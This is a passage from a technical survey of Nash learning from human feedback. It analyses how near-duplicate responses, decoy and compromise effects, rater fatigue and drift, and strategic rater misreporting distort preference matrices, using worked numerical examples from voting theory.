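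Their remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. For example, if the space is a square and three responses lie at its corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) reduces the third response's weight to 0.025. The near-copy gets 0.395, while the first two responses drop only to 0.34 and 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues prove that reward training with these weights is robust to near-copies, but they leave open how common near-copies are in real datasets. Halpern and colleagues add that the guarantee depends on the chosen measure of distance, so the developer still has to decide when two responses count as similar.

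The weights do not correct best-of-slate labels, because they change only how much each comparison counts. In the pet example, they would be about one half for "dog" and a quarter for each of the other words. The wrong value of 0.57 would remain, and "dog" would still come first, with a weighted win rate of 0.54 against 0.46 for "cat".

With accurate pairs, NLHF needs no such weights because its unregularised equilibrium has a property that voting theorists call cloning-consistency, which Tideman proposed in 1987. Responses are clones if they all compare in the same way with each response outside their group. Cloning-consistency requires that the shares of the outside responses do not depend on how many clones there are or how raters rank the clones among themselves. Ratings based on scores lack this property. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues,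 2023) gives an example with game-playing agents where A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the data, Elo ratings predict that A beats C only about 63% of the time. The equilibrium is A for any number of copies of B.

The equilibrium also satisfies the stronger property that Brandl and colleagues use to characterise maximal lotteries, composition-consistency. It determines how clones divide their common share:

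share of a clone = share of the group × share the clone would get if the group stood alone.

Suppose A, B and C form a cycle with equal margins, so the Nash equilibrium gives each a third of the probability. Now suppose A comes in two phrasings with identical win rates against B and C. If 60% of raters prefer the first phrasing to the second, the first gets all of A's third and the second gets nothing. If A instead came in three such phrasings that formed their own cycle with equal margins, each would get a ninth.

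A similar result for the regularised game follows from its defining equation. Exact copies that raters cannot tell apart have the same win rate against the equilibrium policy, so their combined probability is proportional to their combined probability under the reference policy μ. Adding more copies makes no difference unless it changes that total. The number of copies does matter in inclusive learning, another method without a separate reward model, which Xu and colleagues analyse. It treats the model's own log-probabilities as rewards and aims to reflect the diversity of preferences. If 60% of people prefer a category of ten equivalent responses to a category of m, the model gives the majority's category a probability of 15/(15 + m), which is 13% when m is 100. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word a long answer than a short one.

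Exact copies are rare in generated text. Near-copies can still disturb the equilibrium, but the effect is often less serious than it sounds. Suppose each response in a cycle beats the next with probability 0.60, and we add A′, which matches A except that it wins 41% of comparisons against C instead of 40%. Raters are evenly split between A and A′. A's share then falls from a third to zero, while A′ gets 34.5%, B 31.0% and C 34.5%, so the combined share of A and A′ rises by only about one percentage point. Brandl and colleagues' continuity result shows that, if the equilibrium was unique before the copy arrived, the combined share of near-copies approaches that of exact copies as they become more alike. Large jumps then affect only which wording the model uses. If A and B had been exactly tied, however, a slightly better copy of A could take all the weight from B.

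Two further properties limit the influence of extra responses. Agenda-consistency implies that if the equilibrium over a large set of responses uses only a few of them, it remains an equilibrium when the developer deletes the rest. Brandl and colleagues note that this requirement is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and warn readers not to confuse it with Arrow's condition. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* considers weaker clones, which are either indistinguishable from an existing option or strictly inferior to it, and proves that adding them leaves the weights of the other options unchanged in its robust variant. The same holds for the ordinary equilibrium, because if A cannot do better than break even against the policy, neither can a response that does no better than A against anything.

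### Attraction and compromise

All these guarantees assume that a new response adds a row and a column to the matrix but leaves the existing entries unchanged. They don't apply if the new response changes how raters judge the old ones, and psychologists have described two ways this might happen.

The attraction effect comes from adding a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than one of the original options but not the other. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a study of language models that imitate individual consumers, defines the effect as an increase in preference for the option that is clearly better than the decoy. The compromise effect occurs when a third option makes one of the original two more popular by making it look like a middle course. Huber, Payne and Puto described the attraction effect in 1982, Simonson examined both effects in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989),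 and Tversky and Simonson later proposed a formal model of preferences that depend on context.

A hypothetical case shows how attraction could affect NLHF. Response A is detailed and response B is short. When shown only these two, 48% of raters prefer A. The developer then adds D, a copy of A with an obvious factual mistake. A looks careful next to D, and 55% of raters rank it above B. The labels from these rankings make A the Condorcet winner, so the unregularised model always answers A instead of B. With τ = 0.008 and a reference policy that treats A and B equally, A's share of the two rises from 8% to 99.8%. If only some of the labels come from rankings that include D, A still wins once those labels exceed two sevenths of the total.

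D is a weaker clone of A. Such a response does not affect the equilibrium if it is in the matrix but raters don't see it when they compare A and B. Here they did see it, and it changed the cell for A and B, so deleting D's row and column after collecting the labels would not help. Full rankings, which solved the problem with "cat" and "feline", do not help either, because D has influenced each rater's ranking too.

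The two problems also bias the labels in opposite directions. With best-of-slate labels, extra versions of A divide A's supporters and make A look less popular than it is, while under the attraction effect, slightly worse versions of A make it look more popular. The shifts from the attraction effect would cancel on average if decoys for A and B appeared equally often and had equally strong effects. But a developer who samples slates from a model that mostly writes detailed answers will collect more decoys for detailed answers than for short ones.

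Choice shares can show which problem is present. If every rater has a fixed ranking, anyone who picks A from {A, B, D} would also pick A from {A, B}, so adding D can lower A's share of the choices but never raise it. The pet example is consistent with fixed rankings, because "dog" stays at 40% and "cat" drops from 60% to 30%. No mixture of raters with fixed rankings could produce a rise from 48% to 55%.

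The compromise effect could lead raters to favour a response merely because it falls in the middle of the slate. Suppose that, in pairs, a short answer beats a medium one 54% of the time and a long one 56% of the time, and the medium answer beats the long one 52% of the time. The short answer is the Condorcet winner. If showing all three together adds six points to the medium answer's chances against each of the others, it beats the short answer 52% of the time and the long one 58% of the time, so the model learns to give medium answers. The length that counts as medium depends on the range of lengths on the slate, which can shift during training if the current policy supplies the slates.

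It is unclear how much of this applies to people who judge a model's responses. Researchers dispute even the basic attraction effect. For example, *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a paper titled *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*. The seven-point shift above is therefore an illustration, not an estimate. A decoy should also work best when people can easily see that another option beats it on every count, which is easier with a product's price and quality than with several paragraphs of text. Results from models can't replace data on people, since *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found the reverse of attraction in one such system, where similar options drew probability away from each other.

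A developer can measure slate effects by randomly assigning raters to see the same pair of responses, A and B, either alone or with a third response. With about 400 labels in each condition, a seven-point difference would be two standard errors. The third response should sometimes be a worse version of A and sometimes a worse version of B, and the developer should record which, because the two could shift preferences in opposite directions and cancel out in the average. Raters who see three responses should rank all of them. If they only pick their favourite, similar responses will split the votes and distort the comparison between A and B even when nobody's preference has changed.

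## Fatigue and drift while labels are collected

Even a well-designed comparison gives a usable preference probability only if the rater's answer does not depend on when they give it. Training takes thousands of labels, so raters may work for hours at a time and a project can run for months. Within a session, raters may tire, grow bored or get better at the task. Over months, the developer may rewrite the instructions or hire new raters, and tastes may change. NLHF has one preference probability for each pair of responses, so it combines labels from all of these times.

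### How labels change during a project

The most detailed measurements come from people labelling single texts. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, between March and May. Agreement, measured by a κ statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last. Two of the students also began to give the same label many times in a row, which the researchers interpret as labelling on autopilot.

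If each student picks a label at random a share λ of the time, and the students would otherwise always agree, then κ equals (1 − λ)². Applied to these figures, the formula gives a rate of guessing that rose from about 4% to about 22%. Both are rough upper estimates, since some of the disagreement was surely genuine.

Fatigue may not be the main cause of the decline. For tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, κ was 0.98, but it was 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The students labelled the early batches at nearly the same time and the last one about 20 days apart, so the effects of the gap and the batch are hard to separate. The later batches also coincided with tests and deadlines. A κ of 0.98 is oddly high for a task in which the researchers call the line between "negative" and "neutral" ambiguous. Students who sat together may have influenced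 each other, although the paper describes them as working independently. If so, part of the decline reflects the end of that influence.

Speed was a poor sign of fatigue. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, but the largest drop came between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. The students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) also found that people speed up over roughly their first 25 tweets, which looks more like practice than fatigue. A developer who discards fast answers could therefore remove experienced raters and keep tired ones.

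Practice does not necessarily make annotators agree more. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in the same texts before and after a long round of annotation. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α, went from 0.319 to 0.327, which was not a significant change. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among experts and stayed at about 0.29 among non-experts. The paper also notes that someone who learned from the task would have to change some answers, so a changed label is not always a worse one.

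There is much less evidence on comparisons between model responses. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality declined less over long sessions with its own labelling method than with simple choices. The study had only five annotators per method, so the difference may be due to who was in each group.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this more directly. Ten people judged 75 pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". That gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. Still, the gap fits the repeated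 ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues collected and suggests that raters are least consistent on close pairs.

The researchers responded by testing their model only on the "much better" labels. Filtering NLHF training data this way would change what the matrix measures. If 60 of 100 raters slightly prefer A and the other 40 strongly prefer B, dropping the slight preferences makes B the unanimous winner.

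### Tired raters who guess

Suppose a tired rater answers at random with probability λ and otherwise answers normally. If λ is the same for every pair, fatigue has the same effect as any other random answering. It multiplies every margin by 1 − λ, which leaves the unregularised equilibrium unchanged and makes the regularised one behave as if τ were τ/(1 − λ). For example, when λ = 0.22, a τ of 0.008 acts like 0.0103. The developer can correct for this by lowering τ.

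Fatigue is unlikely to affect every pair equally, however. *Online Versus Offline NMT Quality* (2020), a study of machine translation, found that annotators agree less about long segments, possibly because these demand more mental effort. Length had little effect on agreement in the tweets that Abdulmumin and colleagues studied, with κ between 0.73 and 0.77, but tweets are all short. Comparing two answers of several paragraphs each takes much more effort.

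Take a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all with margins of 0.10. Let A be a short answer, and B and C long ones. Tired raters still judge A properly against either rival, but they guess half the time when they have to compare B with C, so that margin falls to 0.05. Each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives

pA : pB : pC = 0.05 : 0.10 : 0.10.

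The share of A, the short answer, falls from one third to 0.2 even though raters' judgements of it have not changed. The other two answers rise from one third to 0.4 each. Adding a penalty of τ = 0.008 with a uniform reference policy makes little difference, and the shares become about 0.20, 0.38 and 0.42. As with other small errors in the matrix, the loss in win rate is modest. Under rested raters' preferences, the best rival beats the unregularised policy 52% of the time.

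Abdulmumin and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether real fatigue affects all distinctions or only the hard ones. They report that confusion between "negative" and "neutral" grew in the later batches while confusion involving the rarest labels remained negligible. But in their discussion, they attribute the decline to more confusion across all pairs of labels.

### Tired raters who follow a rule

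Some raters who want to save effort may always click on the left-hand response instead of guessing. This amounts to guessing if the developer randomises the order, but long runs of clicks on one side would reveal it. When the order is random, a rater who is choosing between the responses should average about two clicks per run.

A rule based on content does far more damage. Suppose a share λ of answers simply go to the longer response. The long answer's measured win rate becomes (1 − λ)p + λ, where p is its true rate. If p is below one half, the majority reverses once

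λ > (1/2 − p) / (1 − p).

If raters' true rate of preferring the longer response is 0.45, that response gains a majority once 9% of answers pick the longer response by rule. The threshold is 17% for a true rate of 0.40 and 29% for 0.30. Guessing can't reverse a majority. If the 22% estimated from the tweets were rule-following, it would overturn majorities of up to about 64% for a shorter response. Because the rule applies to every pair, a response longer than all its rivals could become the Condorcet winner without being anyone's considered favourite.

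Developers who monitor agreement between raters would miss a drift toward always picking the longer answer, because that drift can raise agreement. Two raters who each independently pick the longer answer 40% of the time agree on 52% of comparisons, while two who always pick it agree on all of them. Falling agreement may mean that raters are guessing, but rising agreement can mean either that they have learned the task or that they have settled on the same shortcut.

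Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the general problem for reward-based training. They treat each label as depending on the rater's state, such as attention or mood, so the data reflect an average over states. Shifts that are independent and centred on a stable preference act as noise, but shifts that persist in one direction remain after averaging, even if raters never influence each other. They are concerned, for example, about workers who move between moderating distressing content and comparing model responses. They present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have not yet measured it.

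Preference datasets often include timestamps but usually lack records of breaks, workload and time on task. Without those records, it is hard to tell whether raters choose long answers as a shortcut when tired or because they prefer them. Chen and colleagues found that people differ stably in how much weight they give to length, though a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate any one person's weight well. A better test compares the same raters' choices early and late in their sessions, with answer pairs randomly assigned to positions in the session. If length predicts their choices more strongly late in the session, they are probably using it as a shortcut.

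### Labels from before and after a change

If raters' preferences drift over months, the trained model can give a response that current raters reject. In the earlier example of pooled labels, raters prefer A to B 70% of the time under one condition and 40% under the other. If those conditions are the first and second years of a project, and each year supplies half the labels, the pooled preference for A is 55%. The unregularised model therefore always answers A, although current raters prefer B 60% of the time.

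Collecting more labels in the same proportions only makes this result more certain. New labels would have to outnumber old ones by two to one before B won, so at a steady rate of labelling, it would take two years to outweigh one year of outdated labels.

Drift can also create a cycle if the developer collects different pairs at different times. Suppose all raters rank the responses ABC in spring, BCA in summer and CAB in autumn. The developer compares A with B in spring, B with C in summer, and C with A in autumn. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 1. These win rates sum to 3, which exceeds the limit of 2 in the test used by Regenwetter and colleagues. The test would therefore suggest that the raters are intransitive, even though every rater was consistent at every moment. If the developer spread the comparisons of each pair evenly over the whole period, the sum would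 be 2, which is within the limit.

It is uncertain how fast tastes change in practice. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written for the PRISM dataset about two years earlier, in 2023, and let them revise their answers. The average edit was 56.7 characters with a standard deviation of 104.7, which suggests that most people changed little and a few rewrote a lot. Seeing their old answers may have encouraged people to keep them. Chen and colleagues also found that people's stated priorities reveal little about the concrete features they rate highly, so a person's principles could stay the same while their labels drift. The matrix can change more abruptly with new instructions or new raters, or if using the model changes what people like.

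### Following a moving equilibrium

Even when Nash-MD trains on live judgements, so that each update uses current preferences, its shrinking steps make it slow to absorb a late change. Its convergence proof also assumes a fixed equilibrium. With the step sizes of Munos and colleagues, update t multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most t/(t + 2), apart from a small added error. If the preference matrix changes after update s, multiplying these factors shows that the distance to the new equilibrium falls to at most about (s/t)² of its starting value by update t, again apart from the added error.

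Reducing it to 1% therefore takes until update 10s, where s is the number of updates before preferences change. A change after 1,000 updates takes another 9,000 updates to reach that level, and one after 10,000 takes another 90,000. The proof guarantees these figures only if preferences change just once, though the algorithm may do better.

A constant step size η would keep the algorithm equally responsive throughout, but it would never settle completely. The same inequality then allows a remaining distance of up to 2η/τ even if the matrix doesn't change. With τ = 0.1, limiting this distance to 0.01 requires η = 0.0005. At that step size, the guaranteed distance halves only about every 14,000 updates. Larger steps follow changes faster but leave a larger error.

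Game theorists have studied this trade-off for zero-sum games whose payoffs change from round to round. In *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) propose judging players by comparing their total payoff with the sum of each round's game value. An earlier measure used the value of the single game obtained by summing all the payoff matrices. In their example, the game's value is 0 in the first half of the rounds and 1 in the second, but the summed game has an average value of 0. Under the earlier measure, players who use the correct equilibrium in every round still appear to miss the target by T/2 over T rounds.

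Neither of these measures is much use for preference games. A policy that plays against itself always receives one half, which is the value of every preference game, so it scores perfectly however bad its responses are. Zhang and colleagues also use the duality gap, which does detect failure. For a policy playing against itself, the gap is twice the amount by which the best rival's win rate against it exceeds one half.

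The algorithm from Zhang and colleagues keeps the average gap small if the total variation in the games, Q, grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. One form of the bound is proportional to (Q/T)^(1/4), ignoring logarithms and the size of the game. Even if Q is only 1% of T, this factor is about 0.32 on a payoff scale from −1 to 1, so the guarantee is weak unless the games change very slowly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no meaningful guarantee is possible when the games change drastically. Their players also learn after every round how each possible action would have done against the opponent, whereas a rater's label covers a single pair.

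In *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) give recent rounds more weight when they measure the gap, so that good early performance cannot hide a current failure. They derive conditions under which this discounted gap goes to zero, meaning that play follows the moving equilibrium. Their bounds still depend on how much the payoffs and the equilibrium move.

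Labels arrive more as they do in duelling bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. *ANACONDA* (2022) explains that a fixed benchmark loses its meaning when preferences change, because there may be no option that stays good throughout. Researchers therefore use dynamic regret, which compares each choice with the best option at that moment. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, prove that with K options, T comparisons and S changes in preferences, total dynamic regret grows no faster than √(SKT), up to logarithmic factors. For preferences that drift continuously by a total of V, the rate is V^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

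With 10 possible responses, five changes and 100,000 comparisons, the first formula gives an average loss of about 0.02 per comparison. With a million possible responses it gives about 7, which guarantees nothing because the loss cannot exceed one half. A language model can produce far more than a million responses, so a useful guarantee would have to use similarities between responses. *ANACONDA* also assumes a Condorcet winner in every round, which excludes the cycles that motivate NLHF.

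### Discounting old labels

A developer with a stored dataset can give old labels less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) do this in *Right Now, Wrong Then* with non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), which modifies the usual way of training a model directly on labels. They multiply the training loss for a label from time step t by γ^(T − t − 1), where T is the present time step and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a label loses half its weight in about 14 steps.

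NS-DPO lets the scores r(y, t) change over time but assumes a Bradley-Terry model at every moment, so it cannot represent a preference cycle at any one time. The weighting does not need this assumption. A developer using NLHF could apply the same weights when fitting the preference model, which would then estimate a weighted average of past preference probabilities. Son and colleagues did not test this, and their guarantees do not cover it.

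The table applies such weights to the example of A and B, assuming 10 labels at each of 100 time steps and a true P(A ≻ B) of 0.70 for the first 50 steps and 0.40 for the last 50.

| γ | Weight on current preferences | Expected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 50% | 0.550 | 0.015 |
| 0.99 | 62% | 0.513 | 0.016 |
| 0.95 | 93% | 0.421 | 0.025 |
| 0.90 | 99% | 0.402 | 0.036 |
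| 0.50 | over 99% | 0.400 | 0.089 |

Discounting old labels more strongly removes the bias they cause, but it leaves fewer labels to average over, so the estimate becomes noisier. At γ = 0.50 the estimate is right on average, but it gives the wrong majority about one time in eight. If preferences had never changed, discounting would only add noise.

Son and colleagues split the error in the same way, into a learning error from limited data and a tracking error from drift. For a simplified class of policies, they prove that the loss in expected reward shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of labels and the total drift is held fixed. Standard results without drift have n^(−1/2), so halving the loss takes 16 times as many labels with drift, compared with four times as many without it. Their proof sets γ to 1 − √(B/(dT)), where B is a limit on the total drift and d is the number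 of parameters, so the developer has to know B in advance.

In the synthetic experiment, preferences stay fixed for a third of the 100 time steps, change gradually for a third, and then stay fixed again. The formula would give γ ≈ 0.94 here, but the choice mattered little, since accuracy stayed above 80% for values of γ from 0.5 to 0.97. Using only the most recent labels also worked, but it trained more slowly and depended more on choosing the right cut-off.

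They then trained the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 10,000 comparisons from a dataset called UltraFeedback. One reward model supplied the labels up to a certain time step and another supplied them afterwards. The two disagreed on 50% to 100% of pairs, depending on the experiment. NS-DPO did no better than ordinary training when they disagreed on 70% or less. When they disagreed on nearly all pairs and the switch came late, its advantage reached about 20 percentage points, because it gives newer labels more weight. If the switch comes at step 81, the new labels are 20% of the data, but with γ = 0.95 they receive about 65% of the weight.

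NS-DPO helped less when preferences changed gradually. For questions on global issues, the researchers gradually moved the labels from American opinion towards that of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, against about 55% for ordinary training. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary data, because the researchers kept only questions on which the two countries differed by at least 0.2. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model might learn the trend itself, barely helped.

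In another experiment, the labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, and the researchers set γ with a formula that used the date of the switch, which a developer would rarely know. The drift in these experiments came from reward models or from blending survey results. The experiments therefore show that discounting can correct for drift, but they don't measure how much drift real labels contain.

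Discounting also assumes that newer labels are better, which conflicts with the evidence on fatigue. In the Setswana project, the last batch had the lowest agreement, and weighting labels by recency would have given that batch the most influence. A fixed set of pairs that raters judge again every month can help separate fatigue from drift. With 400 labels a month for one pair, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a change from 0.70 to 0.40 immediately. If the change appears only late in sessions, the developer should shorten the sessions and keep the older labels. If it also appears among rested raters, some of the original raters can judge the pairs under both the old and the new instructions, which can show whether the cause is the wording, the new raters or a change in taste.

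## Raters who answer to steer the model

Fatigue and drift distort labels, but raters may also distort them on purpose. A strategic rater gives whatever answers will move the final policy towards responses they like, even if that sometimes means choosing the worse of two responses. Careless raters have no such aim. People who corrupt data maliciously want to damage the model or plant a behaviour in it, and they may have no honest preference between the responses. Strategic raters do have honest preferences and will report them whenever that serves them best, so how much they lie depends on how the developer turns labels into a policy.

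The players in NLHF's game are policies, so describing strategic raters requires a larger game with two stages. In the first, each rater decides what to report about every pair. In the second, the developer averages the reports into a preference matrix and trains the model to the equilibrium of that matrix. The Nash guarantee covers only this second stage. Raters judge the outcome by their true preferences, and the method is strategyproof if honest answers are each rater's best choice whatever the others report.

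### How a false answer can pay

Suppose three equal groups of raters rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, from best to worst. With honest reports, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, and the unregularised equilibrium gives each response a one-third share. Now suppose some raters in the first group falsely report that they prefer B to A. The table applies the earlier formula for cycles, in which each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two.

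| Share of all raters who lie | Reported P(A ≻ B) | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 5% | 0.617 | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.259 |
| 10% | 0.567 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.167 |
| 15% | 0.517 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.048 |
| 20% | 0.467 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When 10% of raters lie, the probability of the first group's favourite response rises from 33% to 42%, and that of their least favourite, C, falls from 33% to 17%. Everyone in the group gains, however much they value B, because probability has moved only from C to responses they like better. If they compared a response from the new policy with one from the old, they would prefer the new one 42% of the time and the old one 25% of the time, and the two would be the same the rest of the time. The third group, which ranks C first, is worse off.

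A gains from the false votes against it because they shrink its advantage over B. C's share offsets that advantage, as explained earlier, so C's share shrinks too, and A and B split what C loses.

The lie can backfire if too many people tell it. If 20% of all raters lie this way, B beats both rivals and the model never gives A. The first group is then worse off than if everyone had answered honestly, provided its members value B less than the average of A and C. The group does best when just under half its members lie, which is hard to arrange without knowing what the others are doing. The other groups can also lie. If liars from each group make up 10% of all raters and swap their own top two responses, all three margins shrink equally. The model then gives each response a third of the time, as it would if everyone were honest, although the matrix understates every majority.

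Raters can get part of the benefit without lying. If the same 10% skip comparing A with B, A's measured win rate against B falls to 0.63, and the shares become 36% for A, 36% for B and 28% for C. Consistency checks would miss both the skipping and the lying. The liars report BAC, a ranking another rater could honestly hold.

A penalty of τ = 0.008 with a uniform reference policy hardly changes the result. With 10% lying, the shares are about 40% for A, 43% for B and 17% for C. A much stronger penalty reduces the temptation to lie. Linearising the equilibrium equation around the even cycle shows that, at τ = 0.1, a small lie of this kind lowers A's share slightly, so the lie helps the first group only if B's value to them is more than 29% of the way from C's value to A's. At τ = 1, that threshold rises to 89%.

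As τ grows further, each label just moves a little probability from the losing response to the winning one, so raters do best by choosing the response they prefer. But their labels then have little effect on the model. If τ = 1 and the reference policy assigns equal probability to two responses, A and B, the model produces A only 62% of the time even when every rater prefers it.

### When manipulation works

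The unregularised equilibrium is a maximal lottery, so voting theorists' results about manipulating maximal lotteries apply to it directly. *On the Tradeoff between Economic Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Aziz, Brandt and Brill, 2013) gives an example with five voters, whose honest rankings are ACB, ABC, BCA, BCA and CAB. The maximal lottery gives each option a probability of one third. If the first voter claims to prefer B to C, A's probability rises to three fifths, while B's and C's fall to one fifth each. The voter helps their favourite by lying only about the other two options, because A's probability depends on the margin between B and C.

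In both examples the liar gains however strong their preferences are. Other cases depend on how people compare one random policy with another. Aziz, Brandl and colleagues (2018) consider four ways of comparing them in *On the tradeoff between efficiency and strategyproofness*. In *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022) assume that a person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better outcome, which is the preference game's comparison applied to one rater. They report that, by this standard, maximal lotteries are open to manipulation in most elections where every option loses to some other option, the cases in which NLHF mixes its answers.

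A strict Condorcet winner offers much better protection. Brandl and colleagues note that maximal lotteries cannot be manipulated when one exists. A single rater who compares policies in this way can weaken the winner only by lying about its comparisons with responses they like less. Any resulting mixture contains at least as much of those responses as of the ones they like better than the winner, so the rater gains nothing by this comparison. But a rater with an intense preference for one response might still welcome such a mixture.

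A group of raters can lie to overturn a Condorcet winner to their advantage. Suppose 30% of raters rank the responses ABC, 45% rank them BAC and 25% rank them CAB. A beats B 55% of the time and C 75% of the time, so the outcome is always A if everyone answers honestly. If the whole second group claims to rank them BCA, C appears to beat A 70% of the time, which creates a cycle. The equilibrium becomes 50% A, 40% B and 10% C. The second group benefits only if A is worth less than 80% as much to them as B, counting C as zero. Liars must make up more than a quarter of all raters to create the cycle, because they have to push A's 75% win rate against C below half.

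If honest answers lead the model to always give response A, even a large group of raters who all prefer B cannot make it always give B by lying. Their honest answers already favor B over A, so false ones cannot help B beat A. Aziz and colleagues prove a more general version of this result and point out that many common voting rules lack this protection.

Borda's rule, which reward-based training follows, is one of them. In the colour example, red wins with seven individual comparisons to blue's six. If two of the three blue supporters falsely say they prefer green to red, red's total falls to five and blue wins. Under the Nash solution blue wins anyway, so those raters have no reason to lie.

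Brandt and colleagues report that, by their standard, abstaining altogether can't benefit anyone under a maximal lottery either. This result does not cover raters who skip only selected pairs.

### What a strategyproof method must give up

Gibbard proved in 1977 that every strategyproof randomised voting rule is a lottery over rules that each either depend on a single voter or can choose only between two options fixed in advance. If the rule must also never select an option that everyone ranks below some other option, only random dictatorships remain, a corollary that Brandl and colleagues attribute to Hugo Sonnenschein. A random dictatorship picks a voter at random and selects that voter's favourite, and the fairest version gives every voter an equal chance of being picked.

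A language model trained this way would give each response as often as raters rank it first. In the colour example, it would answer blue 60% of the time and red 40%, which many people would consider fair. But a model has so many possible responses that nearly every rater could have a different favourite. Suppose 100 raters each have a different favourite and all rank the same response second. At least 99 of them would prefer that response to any given alternative, so the unregularised Nash solution would always give it, whereas random dictatorship never would.

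Random dictatorship also does not prevent collusion. If two of these raters both name the shared second choice as their favourite, each gives up a 1% chance of their own favourite for a 2% chance of the second choice. If other raters' favourites are worth nothing to them, both gain when the second choice is worth more than half as much to them as their own favourite.

When the first voter ranks options equally, the usual remedy is to let more randomly chosen voters break the tie. This can be inefficient, meaning that another lottery would benefit someone without making anyone worse off. Aziz and colleagues give an example with four voters where it produces probabilities of 5/12, 5/12, 1/12 and 1/12, although all four would prefer an even split between the first two options. They doubted that any rule treating voters equally could be both strategyproof and efficient. *Proving the Incompatibility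 of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016) used a computer solver to confirm that no such rule exists if it must also treat all options equally.

Brandt and colleagues show that with four or more options and an odd number of at least five voters, no rule that always selects a Condorcet winner is strategyproof, even if voters compare lotteries by how often each gives the better outcome. A developer who wants to keep majority rule therefore cannot make the method strategyproof by replacing the Nash equilibrium with another solution of the same matrix.

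Three options are an exception. In 1970 Potthoff proposed selecting the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise giving each option a one-third chance. This rule ignores the size of the margins, so the 10% of raters who lie in the first example would achieve nothing. A developer could get the same rule from NLHF by recording only which response the majority prefers in each pair, which turns every win rate into zero or one. Brandl and colleagues note that Kreweras and several later researchers defined maximal lotteries this way. However, a majority of 50.1% would then count as much as a unanimous one, and the protection would no longer hold if the model had four or more responses to choose from.

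### One strategic rater in reward-based training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies strategic raters in RLHF. Each of k raters labels n fixed pairs of responses. A rater's true reward for a response is a weighted sum of its known features, and honest labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A strategic rater chooses false weights and answers as if those were their own. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across raters.

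In one of their examples, response A scores 1/2 on each of two features, and response B scores 3/4 on the first and zero on the second. One rater cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second, with equal weight. If both are honest, the total reward is 1 for A and 3/4 for B, so a method that maximises the total selects A. The first rater can change this by pretending to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first. A's reported total then falls to 1/2, below B's 3/4, so the method selects B. The first rater's true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the other rater's falls from 1/2 to zero.

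This lie would not work in NLHF. Each rater prefers a different response, so the vote is tied, and the first rater can do no more for B than vote for it, which they would honestly do anyway. Because NLHF gives each rater one vote per comparison, they can't influence the result by claiming to care more than they do, as they can in reward-based training. Raters whose honest answers would vary can still exaggerate a little by always choosing the response they slightly prefer.

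Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one strategic rater makes the learned policy almost worthless. Everyone else cares moderately about a feature that only option A has. The strategic rater cares about a different feature, which option B has in a tiny amount. B also has a lot of a third feature that nobody values. By pretending to like this third feature extremely strongly, the strategic rater outweighs all the others combined, and the method selects B.

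A single rater cannot do this much damage under NLHF. If a rater supplies a share s of the labels for every pair, their lies change each entry of the preference matrix by at most s. The unregularised policy therefore still wins at least 1/2 − s of true comparisons against any rival, by the bound derived earlier. With 100 equally active raters, one liar can lower this guarantee from 50% to 49%. The welfare guarantee falls by less than 0.01 on a scale from zero to one, under its assumptions about how people choose and with β = 4.6. The policy itself can still change sharply if two responses are nearly tied.

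In the cycle with 10% of raters lying, the bound allows the learned policy's win rate to fall to 40%. It actually falls to 46%, against a rival that always answers A.

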